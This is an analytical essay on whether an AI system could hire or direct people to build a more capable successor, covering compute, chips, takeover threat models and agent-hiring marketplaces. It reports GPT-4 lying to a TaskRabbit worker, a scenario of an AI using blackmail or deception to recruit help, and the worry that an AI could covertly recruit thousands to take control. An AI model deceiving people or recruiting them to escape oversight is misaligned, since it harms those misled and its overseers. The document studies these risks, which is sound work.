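# Whether an AI system could use human labour to build a more capable AI, and what this would require

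## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Building an advanced AI system takes many people. Researchers choose what to try, engineers write and repair the code that trains the model, contractors write and grade example answers, and other staff buy the hardware and keep it running. An AI system that could do only some of this work might get people to do the rest, and so help produce an AI more capable than itself. That more capable AI is its *successor*, which may be a new version of the same system or a different model.

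Whether an AI system could use human labour to build a more capable AI depends on how the system obtains people's work and on what "more capable" means. Both are easy to leave vague, and much disagreement seems to come from people picturing different cases.

### Three ways to obtain people's work

An AI system could hire people on its own account (*independent hiring*). An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. An agent with some money, perhaps from online trading, could advertise for a freelance engineer, describe one piece of a training program, check the work and pay for it. The system would have to find everything that a company would normally supply, including funds, a name to put on contracts, computing hardware and people willing to take its instructions. It would also need some reason to begin,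 since no employer had asked it to build anything.

A company that already employs researchers could instead put an AI in charge of part of their work. In this arrangement, called *delegated management*, the company already has the payroll and hardware, and the staff follow the system's plans because their employer told them to. The system must be competent enough to plan the work and judge the results, but it doesn't need to want a successor itself, because the company wants one. The executives who gave the system authority can also withdraw that authority.

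An AI system has *influence over developers* when the people building the next model decide what to build partly on the basis of its advice or its analysis of an experiment. The system neither pays them nor gives them orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a strong version, in which a system with great strategic skill positions itself so that programmers and computer scientists make it the focus of their work on raising machine intelligence. Influence can also be ordinary and open, as when a team asks for a recommendation and follows it.

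*AI-directed human labour* means work that people do on instructions that an AI system plans and issues. The term covers independent hiring and delegated management, but it doesn't describe influence well, because the developers may never receive an instruction and may regard the decision as entirely their own. Evidence about one route is therefore of limited use in assessing the others. A trial in which an AI assigns tasks to a company's staff does not show whether the same AI could open a bank account, and a system with no money or authority could still influence its developers if they read what it writes.

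Real cases may well be mixed. If someone gives an agent a budget and tells it to recruit a team, the recruiting looks like independent hiring, but the money and the aim come from a person.

### Human-level systems and superintelligence

A *human-level system* is about as good as a competent professional at a given cognitive task. Any use of the term should name the task, since a system might reach this level at debugging training code and fall well short of it at negotiating a contract. Bostrom instead uses a "human baseline", the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. This baseline suits his purpose of charting general intelligence over time, but it suits questions about AI research less well because a representative adult could not do that research.

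Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because chess is only one field. The definition does not specify which humans set the standard, and there are two candidates.

One possible standard is the best individual. Bostrom seems to use it a chapter later, when he describes superintelligences as intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds. The other is humanity's combined effort, which he calls the "civilization baseline". He reserves "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly beyond that baseline. He also defines a "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. He counts firms, academic communities and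 whole countries as cognitive systems, so this comparison is with organisations.

The two standards are very far apart, as one of Bostrom's thought experiments shows. He imagines a planet with the Earth's present technology and a million times its population. If one person in every 10 billion is a scientist of Newton's rank, about 700,000 such scientists would be alive there at once. Bostrom counts that civilisation as a collective superintelligence because of its numbers and organisation, although its members need not be any cleverer than people are now.

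A system could be more intelligent than any living person and still achieve less than the combined staff of the organisations that build AI. It would be a superintelligence compared with the best individual, but not compared with those organisations, and it would still have a great deal to gain from human labour.

### What counts as an intelligence explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom expresses the idea as a ratio:

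Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so a given effort yields less when recalcitrance is high. Bostrom divides the effort into contributions from the system itself, the project around it and the rest of the world. Early on, nearly all of it comes from people. The "crossover" is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. After that, any gain in capability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

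In one of Bostrom's illustrations, steady human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls as the system improves. If the pattern continues once the system reaches the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom does not offer this as a forecast, and it depends entirely on recalcitrance continuing to fall.

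AI-directed human labour is hard to classify under Bostrom's definition of the crossover, the point after which the system's own actions, rather than work that others perform on it, mainly drive its improvement. The work of an engineer whom the system found, briefed and paid fits both descriptions. If all of that work counts as the system's, a mediocre system with a large budget might pass the crossover very early, but if none of it does, the system gets no credit even for a plan that no person would have thought of. A more sensible measure is the system's *counterfactual contribution*, what it adds beyond what people would have achieved without it. This is harder to observe than hours worked, but it avoids crediting an AI with progress that its employees would have made anyway.

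Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead define the explosion as ending in systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". By that definition, rapid improvement that stalled at the level of a very good research team would not count.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy, and asks what return a system gets from reinvesting cognitive gains in further cognitive gains. He compares this return to the multiplication factor *k* in a nuclear pile, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. If *k* is below one, improvement dies out. If *k* is slightly above one, growth is steady and exponential, much like that of the world economy. An explosion requires *k* well above one, on a short timescale.

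The middle case matters most for human labour. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson. It holds that any single AI is insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, and that for some time the world economy contributes far more to AI research than any system's work on itself. If so, a system might gain more from steering a little of that human effort than from working alone, but one employer among very many, human or artificial, would probably not change the overall pace of AI research by much.

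### How human labour entered the discussion

The argument that machines could design better machines is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

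In this argument, people are needed only to build the first such machine. Good thought this would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's definition, though, compares the machine with an individual, "any man however clever". A machine might surpass every individual designer and still not match the large team that designed it. The definition therefore leads to an intelligence explosion only if we also assume that the machine matches the team, perhaps by running as many copies of itself as the team has members, or that it has a team to work with. Human labour could provide the team in the second case.

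Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter strategically to an AI: intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He says that a system has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them. Two of these tasks could help a system get done what it cannot do itself. Social manipulation includes recruiting human support, and economic productivity brings in wealth, with which the system could buy influence, services and hardware.

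Bostrom also retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from a laboratory by email, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive. Bostrom judges that recruiting this person requires no more than human intelligence, since people talk gullible strangers into things every day. But the recruit only mixes vials, so the scenario is not evidence about whether an AI could get useful research out of skilled people, which is a much more demanding task.

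Bostrom's standard for a "superpower" is very high, and it differs across the six tasks. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the system with the agents it faces, such as rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. (*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the chapter, applies the civilisation-wide standard to all six, but Bostrom's text does not.) A system with the economic superpower would outproduce everyone else combined. Small firms hire engineers without any such capability, so the inclusion of recruitment in a list of superpowers is no reason to think that only a superintelligence could recruit.

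A commenter on the same reading guide gave an example close to the purest form of independent hiring, an AI that can do nothing except trade shares but does it so well that it acquires a large part of the world's assets. The commenter suggested that an intelligence explosion in that case would come from money spent on hiring labour rather than from the AI's own labour. Another commenter replied that the world would close its stock markets before tolerating such dominance by one trader. These are passing remarks on a forum, and neither commenter explains how a system that only trades would know whom to hire or what to ask of them. The example does show that an AI might be able to pay for research without being able to direct it.

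### More capable than what?

A successor could be more capable than the system that helped to build it, or more capable than any existing AI. These are very different achievements unless that system is itself the best existing AI.

An AI system well behind the leading ones might download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, run and modify, and pay an engineer to adapt it. If that model was already stronger than the system, the result would be a successor more capable than the system itself. This would not require any new discovery, and the most capable AI in the world would be no more capable than before. Even if the system had a new model trained from scratch, it could rely on published methods and on people who had already used them.

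To surpass the best AI in existence, the system and the people working for it must find an improvement that the leading developers have not found, or use more computing power than those developers have. They must also do it in time, because the developers are still improving their own systems. A project could start with the world's best AI and build a clearly better one, but still not have the best AI in existence because a competitor had released something better still by the time it finished.

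An intelligence explosion requires AI to surpass the current best system repeatedly. Catching up only brings another system to a level that others have already reached, though this may matter a great deal for safety if nobody supervises the new system. Delegated management at a leading company starts with expert staff, unpublished methods and large amounts of hardware, so it bears directly on whether AI could surpass the current best. A system hiring freelancers on its own starts with none of these, so catching up looks like the more realistic aim.

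Capability may also not be one quantity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, argues that Bostrom shifts between three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, rapid self-reinforcing growth is plausible only if intelligence is a single quantity, while Bostrom's full set of "superpowers" follows only if it means the broad range of cognitive abilities. One reader replied that an AI could improve along several dimensions at once. That may be true, but it does not show that a system good at one of these tasks will be good at the rest. A successor could be better than its predecessor at mathematics and worse at managing people, so anyone who calls one AI "more capable" than another needs to specify at which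 tasks. Uneven ability is also the most obvious reason for a system to use human help.

A general objection to all of this, the circularity objection, is that a system would already have to be a superintelligence to choose the research, direct the people and recognise a real advance. If so, the use of human labour cannot explain how the first superintelligence arises, because the explanation assumes that one already exists.

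## What it takes to build a more capable AI, and which parts still need people

To assess the circularity objection, it helps to know what building an AI involves. One person can do some of the jobs at a keyboard, but others occupy whole industries.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both build frontier models. Anthropic had a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus it published before selling shares, which the blogger thezvi cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo (2026). In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI was planning to grow to about 8,000, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research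 and sales.

These totals include salespeople, who don't make models more capable, so the number of people who directly improve the models must be lower. But the totals leave out contractors who write training data, and everyone who makes chips or builds data centres for other companies.

### Ideas, experiments and code

Work on a new model begins with ideas about what might improve it, such as a different mix of training data, and small experiments to test them. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay, describes this research as messy. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes launch a large training run based on little more than a hunch. In one project, Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples of instruction-following also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, which the essay calls a lucky find.

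Copies of an AI can run many variations of an experiment and keep whatever raises a score. The essay argues that this kind of search probably wouldn't lead anyone to attempt a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language model. One reader replied that the forecasts it criticises already assume AI systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. That answers the objection in principle, but it leaves open when such systems will exist. Developers are trying to build them. Thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI.

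Engineers turn the ideas into software that prepares data, spreads training across thousands of chips and recovers when a chip fails. AI has taken over more of this step than of any other. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The figures come from a company trying to sell shares, and the amount of code is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

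*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows in more detail how few people a large software job can need. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wanted to move it from Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that result. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. The port took 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising it.

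Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours, which produced a written guide for translating one language into the other. After a trial on three files, he had copies of Claude translate all 1,448. One copy translated each file, two others checked the result for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once. Early on, the copies undid one another's changes, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this.

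Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. If he is right, the port took roughly a hundredth of the human time. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and most of the remaining time went on getting the new code to compile and pass Bun's tests.

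Sumner has a conflict of interest. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of its model that was not yet public. The job also suited AI unusually well because a working version of the program already existed. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in a third language, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all.

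An engineer trying out a new training method has no finished version to copy, and a subtle mistake may show up only as a slightly weaker model at the end of an expensive run. The port is therefore good evidence that well-specified software work needs far fewer people than it did, but much weaker evidence about the design of new methods.

### Training data

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, most of which people wrote for other reasons. Developers then train it further on material made for training, such as example answers, problems with worked solutions, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Contractors produce much of this material, and for difficult subjects they need to be experts. For example, only a good mathematician can write a hard maths problem and be sure of the solution.

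Interconnects describes how this work raises a model's scores. When a new test appears, the leading models get between 0 and 5% of it right. Developers can't honestly train on the test questions, but they can pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. Before long, models that may have learned from such data score above 20%. The essay argues that rising test scores therefore shouldn't be read as a general leap in intelligence, which seems fair. But this is also a clear case of human labour directly improving AI, and the people who do the work don't need to know anything about training models.

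This makes expert data unusually easy to buy in pieces. A chemist can write 50 problems with solutions without knowing which model will learn from them, or whether a person or an AI system placed the order. It would be much harder to hire a research team this way, because its members need to know what the others are doing and why.

AI can replace some of these experts. In *distillation*, a weaker model learns from examples produced by a stronger one. According to the essay, much of the recent progress in the later stages of training came from this technique. Distillation works well for catching up, but the best model has no stronger model to learn from, so its developers must find new material elsewhere. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers, so a model can learn from its own successful attempts. Human experts are harder to replace in areas where answers can't be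 checked automatically.

### The training run and testing

The training run itself involves few people. Engineers watch for failing chips and unstable results, and restart the run when something goes wrong. Copies of an AI could probably do most of this monitoring, but they can't supply the *compute*, the hardware and running time that developers use to train, test and run models.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is more than $1.1 million over six months for each of its 5,300 employees,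 including sales staff.

The final training run for a model takes only part of a developer's hardware. Interconnects gives the example of Meta, which used 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to make Llama 3. Experiments and services for users compete for the rest. AI systems doing research would also need some of this hardware to run, so a company that replaced its staff with them would not gain any capacity for experiments.

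Models are tested both during and after training. An AI can run automated tests without help and report whether a new model solves more problems than the last one. Other faults are harder to detect with such tests, such as the excessive flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed in 2025. The same essay expresses doubt that AI supervision could monitor qualities of that sort. People may therefore remain useful as testers even where an AI does most of the engineering, although this doubt dates from 2025 and rests on one writer's impression.

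### Chips, data centres and electricity

Everything described so far depends on physical equipment that AI developers mostly rent. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists fees to cloud companies, rent for data-centre space, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's compute costs. Mint puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Spending more does not add capacity immediately. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was using capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

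More chips need more electricity. If each GPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 16,000 used to train Llama 3 would need about 24 megawatts, and Meta's 400,000 would need about 600 megawatts. An AI could design a data centre of that size and schedule its construction, but people would still have to pour the concrete, connect the power and replace failed parts.

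Making the chips is harder still. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, covers how much depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The debaters are Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which they have never written down.

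Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Even a tenth of that number would be far more people than any AI company employs.

A developer with a few thousand employees pays for chips and data-centre space, and other companies manage the people who provide them. An AI system with enough money could do the same if someone was willing to sell to it, so for most projects it wouldn't need to manage that labour itself.

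### Four scales of project

The number of people an AI system would need depends heavily on how capable the successor is meant to be. The table gives orders of magnitude. The headcounts in its first two rows are rough judgements, and the costs assume the project can rent hardware at ordinary prices.

| Project | Cost | People | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the tools around a model, or fine-tuning an open-weight one | Thousands to a few million dollars | One to about ten | Good data and a clear test of success |
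| Training a model near the open-weight frontier | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Dozens to hundreds | Thousands of chips and experience in using them |
| Surpassing the best existing model | Billions of dollars a year | Thousands | Compute and new ideas |
| Making better chips | Tens of billions of dollars | Tens of thousands at the manufacturer, and many more at its suppliers | Factories, machines and tacit knowledge |

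A system can improve through better instructions, without any change to the underlying model. During the Bun port, copies of Claude began adding long comments to excuse workarounds in the code. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself, adjusting its parameters with a relatively small amount of extra training. One person can do this with an open-weight model, rented chips and a few hundred good examples.

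The successor would be better at the chosen tasks, but perhaps no better at anything else. A system that was already a competent software engineer might need people only to write specialist data, or might not need them at all.

Training a new model from scratch requires far more hardware. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, 16,000 GPUs would cost about $770,000 a day, or $46 million for a 60-day run. That excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and matching the open-weight models of 2026 would take more compute, better methods or both. Published research helps with the methods, but engineers learn how to keep thousands of chips working together mostly through practice.

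A system may have little reason to build a model at the open-weight frontier, since anyone can download one of similar quality. Companies also have reasons to keep releasing these models. Interconnects suggests that one is to reduce demand on their own hardware, because users who run a model themselves pay for the compute. Open-weight models generally lag behind the best private ones, so a project that reached the open-weight frontier would still be behind the leading developers. If the lag were short, the free models would improve quickly enough to overtake a slow project before it finished.

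Surpassing the best existing model means competing with companies like Anthropic, whose research compute for six months cost more than a hundred times as much as the illustrative run above. A system working with freelancers could hardly match that spending. It would need a far more efficient method that worked on a small budget, and finding one normally takes many experiments, which also need compute.

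Delegated management avoids the problem only if the company lets the AI use its hardware. According to Interconnects, developers are unlikely to give AI researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of compute when they have so little to spare. But thezvi reports that Anthropic's prospectus claims the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason to give its models compute as soon as they seem likely to use it well.

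Building better chips requires both design and fabrication. Chip design is mostly done on computers, and an AI could help with it much as it could with other engineering. Fabrication needs a factory, so even an AI that produced an excellent design would have to wait for manufacturing capacity. Google designs its own AI chips, but Cotra and Lee both think a developer can't easily replace TSMC's manufacturing. Cotra also thinks TSMC is expanding too slowly for the demand she expects within a year or two.

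Building a single successor doesn't require making new chips, because the project can rent existing ones. Chip making matters more to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would have to keep improving after the easier software gains had run out.

### How long physical production will need people

In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the point at which AI would no longer need human labour. She defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots that sustain them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This point matters to her work on whether AI could take over the world, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy their own means of support.

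The systems would first have to keep themselves running, which means repairing and eventually replacing power stations, buildings and chips. For a while, they could make room for more copies by using their hardware more efficiently. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also need to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short. Cotra says that no current system could do this.

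Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as what AI can do. A system might be able to operate all the robots needed to run a power station, but it would still depend on human workers if nobody had installed those robots. Cotra doesn't expect this to delay self-sufficiency by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would make so much money from automating their own operations.

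She thinks a self-sufficient population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots have adequate bodies but poor control, so better AI would make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem as well. He says robot hands lack the human hand's touch and precision, and a robot can't replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Even with a good prototype, he expects it would take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred million or billion robots required. He also points to small delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years ago but are still not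 common.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports Cotra's side. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests that skilled physical work depends more on competent control than on a perfect hand. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the robot lasts six weeks without expensive repairs, which is what Lee doubts.

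Binder also considers what would happen if one task in 20 still needed people. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining task, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This suggests that a single unautomated task wouldn't necessarily stop production from growing. The argument is weaker if the remaining jobs need rare knowledge or happen in scattered places. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site to do the 1% of the work that a robot can't.

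Much of the rest depends on tacit knowledge. Cotra gives two reasons to think AI could acquire what the Taiwanese technicians know. Companies would profit from training AI on those jobs, and a good general learner could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that people will try this, but he wonders whether most routine tasks in chip factories are already automated, which would leave the hard-to-transfer expertise as the main obstacle.

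Cotra and Lee are closer to agreeing about an intermediate stage in which an AI directs human labour. Cotra imagines people wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing unskilled physical work while an AI tells them what to do. Lee accepts that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand would be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

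The difference matters for safety because nobody could secretly coerce or recruit tens of millions of people, but Cotra worries that an AI trying to take control might be able to do this with a few thousand, or a few hundred. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many people today's AI systems depend on, and track that number as it falls.

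## How an AI system could recruit and pay people

Adapting an open-weight model may take only one engineer and a few experts to write training data. To hire them, an AI system needs money, an account or legal identity to spend it through, a way to find suitable people, and an offer they will accept. Under delegated management, the company provides all four. In the best-documented cases of agents hiring people without a company's backing, a person seems to have supplied at least the money and the account.

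### Money and an account

The most famous example of an AI hiring someone dates from 2023, and the testers staged much of it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, test whether the model could acquire resources and act by itself. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

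GPT-4 made up that excuse itself, but a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the site for it, because the model couldn't use a web browser. The test showed that a model could write a plausible lie to a worker, but not that it could find, hire and pay one unaided.

AI agents can now use large freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr and Upwork themselves, but they still depend on people for access. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper about agents that hire people, notes that a user must first give the agent card details, a login or both. The agent can then message workers, fill in forms and make the final payment.

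RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened on 1 February 2026, removes some of the practical difficulty of recruiting and paying people. Alexander Liteplo, one of its founders, built it in a day and a half with the help of AI, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent can search for workers, post a task and choose an applicant without opening the website. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an entry in a directory of software services, lists two ways to fund a job, a bank card or a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the dollar), and mentions controls on spending. The marketplace holds the payment until the employer approves the work, according to the company's home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

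Even here, the money passes through institutions that check people's identities. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes signing up as a worker. The site used ordinary cards and bank transfers for payments, and the lawyer learned during registration that paid tasks were not available in Iran.

An agent can therefore already pay for labour if someone gives it the money. A few hundred dollars would cover a lot of errands, but hiring a good engineer for several months would cost tens of thousands, which the card's owner would probably notice. An agent could in principle earn its own budget, but the studies of RentAHuman don't document one that has.

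### What agents and their owners ask for

In the first study of the marketplace, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February, in the site's opening weeks. Each posting carried a code showing how the employer had connected to the site. Employers had posted 204 through the ordinary website and 52 through an API key, which lets a program use the site directly. The other 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Software therefore posted 99 of the 303, or 32.7%.

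The 32.7% share can include jobs that no AI system decided to offer, because a person can write a program that posts jobs or approve every step an agent takes. It can also miss jobs posted by an agent that operates a web browser, because the agent looks like an ordinary visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call the share a lower bound, which is right for automated posting but not for jobs that AI systems decided to offer.

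They looked for signs that no person was typing. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Others reused nearly identical titles, or told workers to send their results to an address reachable only from the employer's own computer. These signs are good evidence of automation, but a simple script would leave the same traces. The software share was highest at the start and fell to 24.3% after the first week, which suggests that some early postings came from people trying out a novelty.

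The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of postings paid under $10. Remote workers could do 91.7% of the jobs, even though the site advertises physical work. Many tasks were trivial, such as following a social media account for $1. An automated system asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a program. One agent offered $90 for a 3D model of a robot shell, with detailed measurements, and received 31 applications.

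Some postings are less mysterious than they look. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent's posting for a person in Barcelona to deliver an item to a named man at an exact time, and they classify the job as relevant to security. Krook quotes what appears to be the same posting, which was for the delivery of a cold Pepsi to the agent's own user.

The postings closest to AI development came from an account called "Cursor Agent", which offered seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code. This suggests that a coding agent can pass part of its work to a freelancer, perhaps without the developer noticing. The study doesn't report whether anyone did the work or how good it was. RentAHuman also advertises data collection, and its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator lists such work for AI and robotics companies among its live projects. This work contributes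 directly to building AI, although the customers here are companies rather than AI systems.

Other employers wanted help with fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in a job interview. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 postings, only one of them wrongly. They wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Still, a marketplace could turn away the crudest of these employers with little effort.

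### Hundreds of thousands of workers and very little work

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. The 303 postings in the study offered 12,049 places in total, or about one for every 45 workers. The number of places exaggerates the demand, because a single posting could offer 500 places for the same one-dollar task.

Employers filled few of these places. The study's figures conflict. A table gives a fill rate of 0.8%, but the text counts 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. The study also gives two totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953, on different pages. Any combination of these figures gives more than 100 applications for each filled place.

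Within a week, people offering their own services had overrun the RentAHuman board meant for agents' tasks, according to Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work there for two days and earning nothing.

Demand was still thin later in the year. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected every listing that searches returned on 31 May and found 779 that advertised an actual task. Employers had already cancelled 404 of them, though some may have done so for ordinary reasons. Two rival marketplaces had one listing between them, and four in August.

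YeckehZaare also recorded that the site labelled the employer as human on 676 listings and as an agent or bot on 72. Those 72 listings came from only 20 names. Their share of the total, about a tenth, can't be compared with the third of postings that came through software in February, because the two studies measured different things. In the February data, nearly every posting was labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software.

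*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Liteplo said in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The article also describes an order that a Hungarian artist placed to see how the platform worked. Someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that falsely said an AI had hired them.

The company now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page. Profiles are free to create, so the total doesn't show how many people are available for work, or how many could debug a training run. Liteplo says that some employers post skilled jobs, such as security audits and software testing, but that the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. Agents clearly have enough willing people for simple work. A more likely reason for the thin demand is that few agents have both a budget and a task they can usefully hand to a stranger.

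### Describing the job and choosing an applicant

Upwork has far more skilled workers than errand sites do. In the interview *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), chief executive Hayden Brown says that a small number of agents also try to open accounts and post jobs there when they can't finish something themselves. They have had little success, because they don't understand clearly enough what the work requires.

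This weakness is plausible because an agent often looks for help with a task it has failed at, and the same gap in its understanding may stop it from explaining the task. A customer who knows little about plumbing can still hire a plumber, because the plumber can look under the sink and work out what the customer needs. But a freelancer who gets a confused description of a machine learning problem would have to ask questions, and the agent would have to give sensible answers.

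Brown gives no figures, and she has a commercial reason to emphasise what agents can't do alone, since Upwork plans to sell the services of agents paired with freelancers. Her remarks date from March 2026, so they may already be too pessimistic. Upwork's AI, Uma, writes job descriptions and conducts interviews for clients, which suggests that the difficulty is smaller when a person knows what they want and the AI only helps them express it.

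The evidence about interviews is much better. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was filling real jobs. The firm received 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to an AI or human interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

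The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). All three figures are relative increases among everyone who applied. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Since the last two increases are almost the same, the AI seems to have found more people worth hiring, who stayed about as often as other hires.

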